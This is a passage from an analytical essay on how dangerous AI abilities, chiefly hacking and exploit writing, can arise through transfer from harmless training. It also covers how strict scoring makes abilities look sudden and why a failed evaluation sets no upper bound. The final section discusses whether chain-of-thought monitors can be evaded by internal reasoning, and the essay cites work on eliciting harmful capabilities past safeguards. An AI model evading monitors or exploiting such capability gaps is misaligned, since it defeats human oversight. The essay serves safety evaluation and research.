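The three explanations are compatible, because transfer and exposure concern the cause of the ability, while steady growth concerns how quickly it rose. Most likely, the model learned attack techniques from published material, general gains made it reliable enough to combine them, and tests that count only complete success made the change look more abrupt than it was. The least certain part is how much the model practiced security tasks during reinforcement learning, because Anthropic's statement is the only direct evidence.

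A list of those tasks would help most, because it would show whether any of them rewarded the model for finding flaws, repairing them or writing exploits, and what share of the tasks did so. Anthropic could show the list to outside reviewers in confidence, as it did with some details of its research advances.

Even a complete list would not show how much the published material contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training data includes security material, and compare their exploits. If the copy trained without it did nearly as well, that would be strong evidence for transfer. This would be extremely expensive at the size of Mythos Preview, but researchers could get a first answer from smaller models.

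Researchers could trace how the ability grew by testing versions of the model saved during training. They could give each version the same amount of compute on exercises that record partial progress, then compare the results with its programming scores. If the ability transferred from programming, the two should rise together. If exploit writing rose sharply while programming stayed flat, and the rise began when security tasks were added to the training, direct practice would be the better explanation.

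Researchers could also give Opus 4.6 thousands of attempts at the same flaws, with prompting as persistent as in the AES work. Two successes in several hundred attempts are too few to estimate its success rate well, and they don't show how many different flaws it could exploit with enough attempts. If it eventually exploited most of the flaws that Mythos Preview did, then Mythos Preview's main advance would be reliability.

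## How a dangerous ability could appear without being trained directly

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from transfer. The smaller experiments make transfer plausible. They also suggest that training a model directly on a hard task can be a worse way to produce an ability than training it on other things.

A network can often run a strategy that training on the task itself would not have found, as with multiplication, parity and star graphs. It can learn the missing strategy, or the missing part of it, from other training, such as on easier problems or written steps. If both are true of a dangerous task, a model may fail every test of it, even after training on it, and then succeed after further training that looked harmless. This could happen without anyone making the model larger or rewarding it for anything dangerous.

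The claim about networks has good support on small tasks, but the claim about harmless training is harder to extend to real dangers. In most of the experiments, researchers chose helper tasks they expected to use the same strategy as the target. A real dangerous ability would have to overlap with ordinary training by accident. Hacking plainly does, because repairing software flaws and exploiting them take many of the same skills. An ability that depends on secret facts or hands-on laboratory practice has less in common with ordinary training.

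### Where the missing strategy could come from

A model could learn a short version of a procedure on harmless tasks and then run it for longer. Qwen 3-32B did this on star graphs, where training on five steps let it beat chance at eight. This works when each extra step repeats an operation the model already has. Reliability limits how long the procedure can run, since a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82% of 20-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. Long real-world tasks also tend to require new operations partway through, and repeating the old ones doesn't help with those.

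Skills that a model learned separately can also combine. Anthropic explains Mythos Preview's abilities this way. Sun and colleagues' bouncing-ball model solved most scenes with two kinds of motion after practicing each kind alone. Yuan and colleagues' experiment may be closer to the worrying case. Their model practiced combining functions on strings and then got better at Countdown, a number puzzle, provided it already had the basic number skills. A programming agent gets a lot of general practice at combining skills, which might likewise help it combine dangerous skills it picked up one at a time from text.

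But Yuan and colleagues' model needed some practice at combining skills, and a model may fail to combine them when joining them requires a new idea. Developers could try to prevent such combinations by keeping the single skills out of the training data. That may be difficult, since 1% of the pretraining data was enough in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, although their models were too small for the exact percentage to apply to large ones.

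Harmless tasks might also fill the gap in difficulty between what a model can already do and a dangerous task. In Manufactoria, training on pattern-matching puzzles made a harder family of puzzles learnable, while training on number puzzles of about the same difficulty did not. But the model then trained on the harder family too. Similarly, a model trained on harmless tasks might still be unable to do the dangerous one but now be able to learn it, which matters most if other people can fine-tune the model. For the ability to appear without training on the dangerous task, the model has to progress from the easier tasks by itself. Ran-Milo and colleagues' language model did this when it solved systems of equations harder than any it had trained on.

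Sun and colleagues doubt that a smooth progression exists for every hard problem in a large mixed collection. They also point out that each hard problem gets only a small share of the attempts, so a rare success is less likely to recur. A progression to any particular ability is therefore less likely to arise by accident. With enough kinds of training task, some may still form, and developers would have trouble spotting them, because average difficulty did not predict which Manufactoria family would work.

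Finally, text, demonstrations or a stronger model can supply the strategy. This way has the best experimental support. Language models learned to trace 20-step routes from written steps in about 20 updates, and an agent got through much of Montezuma's Revenge after learning from one recorded game. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a weaker model trained on a stronger model's harmless chemistry answers closed about 40% of the gap in dangerous chemistry, while training on answers in less related subjects helped much less.

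Copying only works if a person or another model already has the strategy, so it can't explain an entirely new ability. It can also backfire, as it did when Qu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on human solutions.

### Sudden jumps and strict scoring

The explanation so far is that a sudden new ability is a strategy the model finally found during training. An ability can also seem sudden because it grew steadily but the test didn't show the growth, which accounts for part of Mythos Preview's rise.

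*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On one set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the 13-billion-parameter model did clearly better. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted this improvement.

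Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced much of the effect to scoring. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer counts only when all L tokens are right, then

accuracy ≈ pᴸ

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which isn't strictly true. The same arithmetic applies to a task with 20 steps:

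| Success rate per step | Average steps right out of 20 | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 16 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

In a 20-step task, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate on the whole task from 12% to 82%. A score that counted correct steps would rise by only nine percentage points. At 70% reliability per step, a model would most likely fail every problem in a 100-problem test.

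Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the errors in each answer instead of requiring a perfect one, the jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the strict score but used many more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also examined the abilities that researchers had labeled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the right option was the model's top choice.

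Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, warning that scoring by exact match can hide gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat. But they noted that jumps also occur on classification tasks, which have no long answers for errors to accumulate in. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute these jumps to a threshold in the scoring, since a model gets credit only when it ranks the right option first. When they scored Google's LaMDA models by the probability they gave the right option, the jumps disappeared.

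This explains many cases, but not all. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) still saw jumps on two standard tests when they used a score based on probability.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) shows that sudden jumps in ability can also come from random variation between training runs. The researchers trained hundreds of small transformers, which differed only in size and random seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of networks that could add the longer numbers and one of networks that couldn't. The clusters remained when the researchers switched to a continuous score, the loss on the worst token of each answer. The share of successful runs rose gradually with network size. Someone who trained only one network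 of each size could have seen a sudden jump, at a size that depended partly on the random seeds.

Training first succeeded in networks with three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but most runs failed until the networks were well above that minimum. At a given size in between, networks had enough capacity, but whether training found the method depended on the seed, which strict scoring can't explain.

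*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what a network lacks just before an ability appears. It studies Pythia, a family of open language models with many saved checkpoints, in sizes up to 410 million parameters. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right next token stayed near zero and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the gain, so the rest of the earlier network could evidently already do its part. The curves may overstate how sudden the change was, because a probability can grow a thousandfold and still look like zero on a plot, but this doesn't affect the copying result.

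The researchers also trained small transformers to update rows of cells, where each new cell depends on three neighboring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells in a row, the transformer made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased its attention toward the cells it needed, it began to learn after about 100 steps.

Steady improvement and sudden discovery both occur, and the difference matters to anyone watching for a dangerous ability. A test that gives partial credit will show the ability developing if the steps are getting steadily more reliable, but it may show nothing if training hasn't found the strategy yet. When Bai and colleagues trained their network to multiply, for example, even the error on individual middle digits stayed flat.

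### Forecasting a jump

Fine-tuning can give advance notice of some jumps. Snell and colleagues took partly trained language models that could only guess on a test and fine-tuned them on examples of it. Some models then rose above chance, and with more examples, still weaker models did so too. The researchers described this shift with the formula

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the pretraining loss at which the ability starts to appear, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. If D is set to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, the formula predicts when a model will manage the test without fine-tuning. On four standard tests, the best estimates were within 0.1 of the true loss. In some cases, the forecast worked with models that had used only a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear.

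The method works only if fine-tuning succeeds for some of the weaker models. If it always fails, as it did on six-step star graphs, there is nothing to fit the formula to.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, instead predicts when an ability will appear within a single training run. The ability is induction, in which a model given a sequence such as "A B … A" predicts B because B followed A the last time. It relies on an attention head that looks at the previous token, and this head forms first. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. The time this head formed predicted almost perfectly which networks would learn induction sooner, a median of 975 steps (about 15% of the run) in advance. The training loss ranked the networks equally well, but only 50 steps in advance.

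Howe then applied the forecasting rule, unchanged, to 20 new runs, half with a wider network and half with a different artificial language. The jump fell within the predicted range in 19 of them. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the warning period. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came about 84% of the way to the jump, so a rule based on proportions should carry over to new settings better than one based on a fixed number of steps.

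In another artificial language, looking at the previous token was useful for reasons other than induction. The alarm went off in all ten networks that Howe had made incapable of learning induction. Also requiring an early sign of copying eliminated these false alarms.

So far, this approach has worked only for one simple ability whose parts researchers had already identified. Nobody has such a list for exploiting software. Any good programming model would develop some of the likely parts, such as careful debugging, whether or not it went on to develop hacking ability. Howe's simpler alarm failed for this reason.

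### What a failed test can show

Suppose a laboratory trains a model on a dangerous task to find out how capable it could become, and the model never succeeds. The failure shows that the model did not find a strategy with this training from this starting point. It does not establish an upper limit on what the model could do after other training, as Qwen 3-32B's results on six-step star graphs showed.

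The prompt can also affect the score. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 beat guessing on graphs up to five steps deep when it got only the task, and up to seven when the prompt also contained solved examples. A low score may even reflect the format of the answers. Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a small Qwen model 80 times, with different seeds, and retrained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they hadn't learned to answer in the required form.

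When a model fails at a task, experts can wrongly blame its design. According to Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. A much larger model, PaLM, later beat chance without a significant change in architecture.

Evaluators learn more from a failure once they have removed the usual causes of failure. They can add easier versions of the task, reward partial progress, show the model worked solutions, and train long enough to get past a plateau like the one in Manufactoria. If the model still fails after seeing correct steps, limited capacity becomes a more likely explanation, though researchers drew that conclusion too early about GPT-2 Small and multiplication. However, this training may create the dangerous ability that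 the test was meant to detect. Evaluators could use harmless tasks with the same structure instead, but they would then have to show that the structure is the same.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that evaluators use as much fine-tuning, prompting and extra computing time to elicit a model's abilities as a motivated bad actor would. Doing this before release matters because somebody may find a better technique once the model is widely available. But further improvement is always possible, and the paper leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

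This standard suits deliberate misuse better than transfer. If a dangerous ability appears because a developer added harmless tasks to the next round of training, a bad actor doesn't have to do any work to produce it. An estimate of the effort a bad actor would need with today's model wouldn't account for this.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's view that any one-time elicitation is "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and objects that the whole point is to find an upper bound. OpenAI's description is accurate, but it isn't reassuring, because a lower bound doesn't rule out greater abilities.

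Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the same framework because it no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models. If Snell and colleagues are right, a developer who skips such tests loses information about future models as well as about misuse, because what a model can do after fine-tuning today is a clue to what a later model will do from a prompt.

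One way to act on a lower bound is to take precautions before anyone has proved that the ability exists. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of new test results.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe. It doesn't specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, because Anthropic says it can't do so yet. While the risk that a model commits sabotage is merely plausible, the policy accepts that an early argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations". Such an argument depends on how well testers have elicited the model's abilities, and harmless additions to the next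 training run could invalidate it.

Government evaluators have the same difficulty. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, Opus 4.6 got much further when given more compute, so its score isn't an upper limit on what it can do.

### Whether hard tasks force reasoning into the open

Models that have difficulty discovering strategies could also be easier to supervise. If a model can't carry out long reasoning internally, it has to write the steps down, and people or other programs can check them for signs of harmful intent. Xu and colleagues ran their star-graph experiments partly to test this idea.

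Xu and colleagues build on Korbak and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which distinguishes between a model that needs to write out its reasoning and one that only tends to. The need is safer to rely on, because a change in training could remove the tendency. Xu and colleagues also cite Emmons and colleagues' *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) for the finding that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful to its actual reasoning when the model can't do the task without writing it out.

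Xu and colleagues take the limit on star graphs as evidence that current models fundamentally require written reasoning for complex tasks with many steps, but their experiments don't support such a strong conclusion. Monitoring requires a limit that still holds when the training changes, and the five-step limit describes only one way of training a model. Saparov and colleagues' small network went far beyond it after training on many depths. The ordinary training of language models also includes problems of many difficulties, along with plenty of worked solutions.

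Such a limit probably exists for long enough tasks, as Ran-Milo and colleagues' proof about chains suggests. But the proof doesn't show at what length a particular model will have to start writing. The distance a network can trace may double with each layer, so a model with dozens of layers could have the capacity for far more than the seven steps GPT-5.4 managed.

Star graphs may also be harder to learn than most practical tasks because they contain no hints about the right branch. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that theorem proving and programming often provide cues that could partly get around the difficulty of discovering a strategy, but they argue that failure on a task as clean as star graphs is still informative. That is fair, but models might still learn longer internal reasoning on tasks where partial progress earns some credit.

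Evidence from a wider range of tasks is more favorable to monitoring. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* looked for information about later steps and the final answer in the internal states of models writing out their reasoning. The models mostly tracked the next steps and had no precise long-range plan. On harder problems, the correct answer often became clear only near the end. On easier ones, a rough answer sometimes appeared early, and in some cases the models could skip the full written reasoning with little loss of accuracy. The models were free to write as much as they needed, so these results don't show how much they could learn to do internally.

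For now, there is a reasonable case for relying on written reasoning when a task requires many dependent steps, and a weaker case when it requires few. But a harmful decision within a long task may take only a few steps, so the written reasoning may leave it out even if the model has to write out the rest.

Internal reasoning can also improve through transfer, as it did on star graphs. After each major change in training, a developer that relies on monitoring would therefore have to remeasure how much its model can do without writing anything down. Those measurements have the same problem as tests for dangerous abilities, because a model that fails to reason internally in one test may succeed after different training or with a better prompt.
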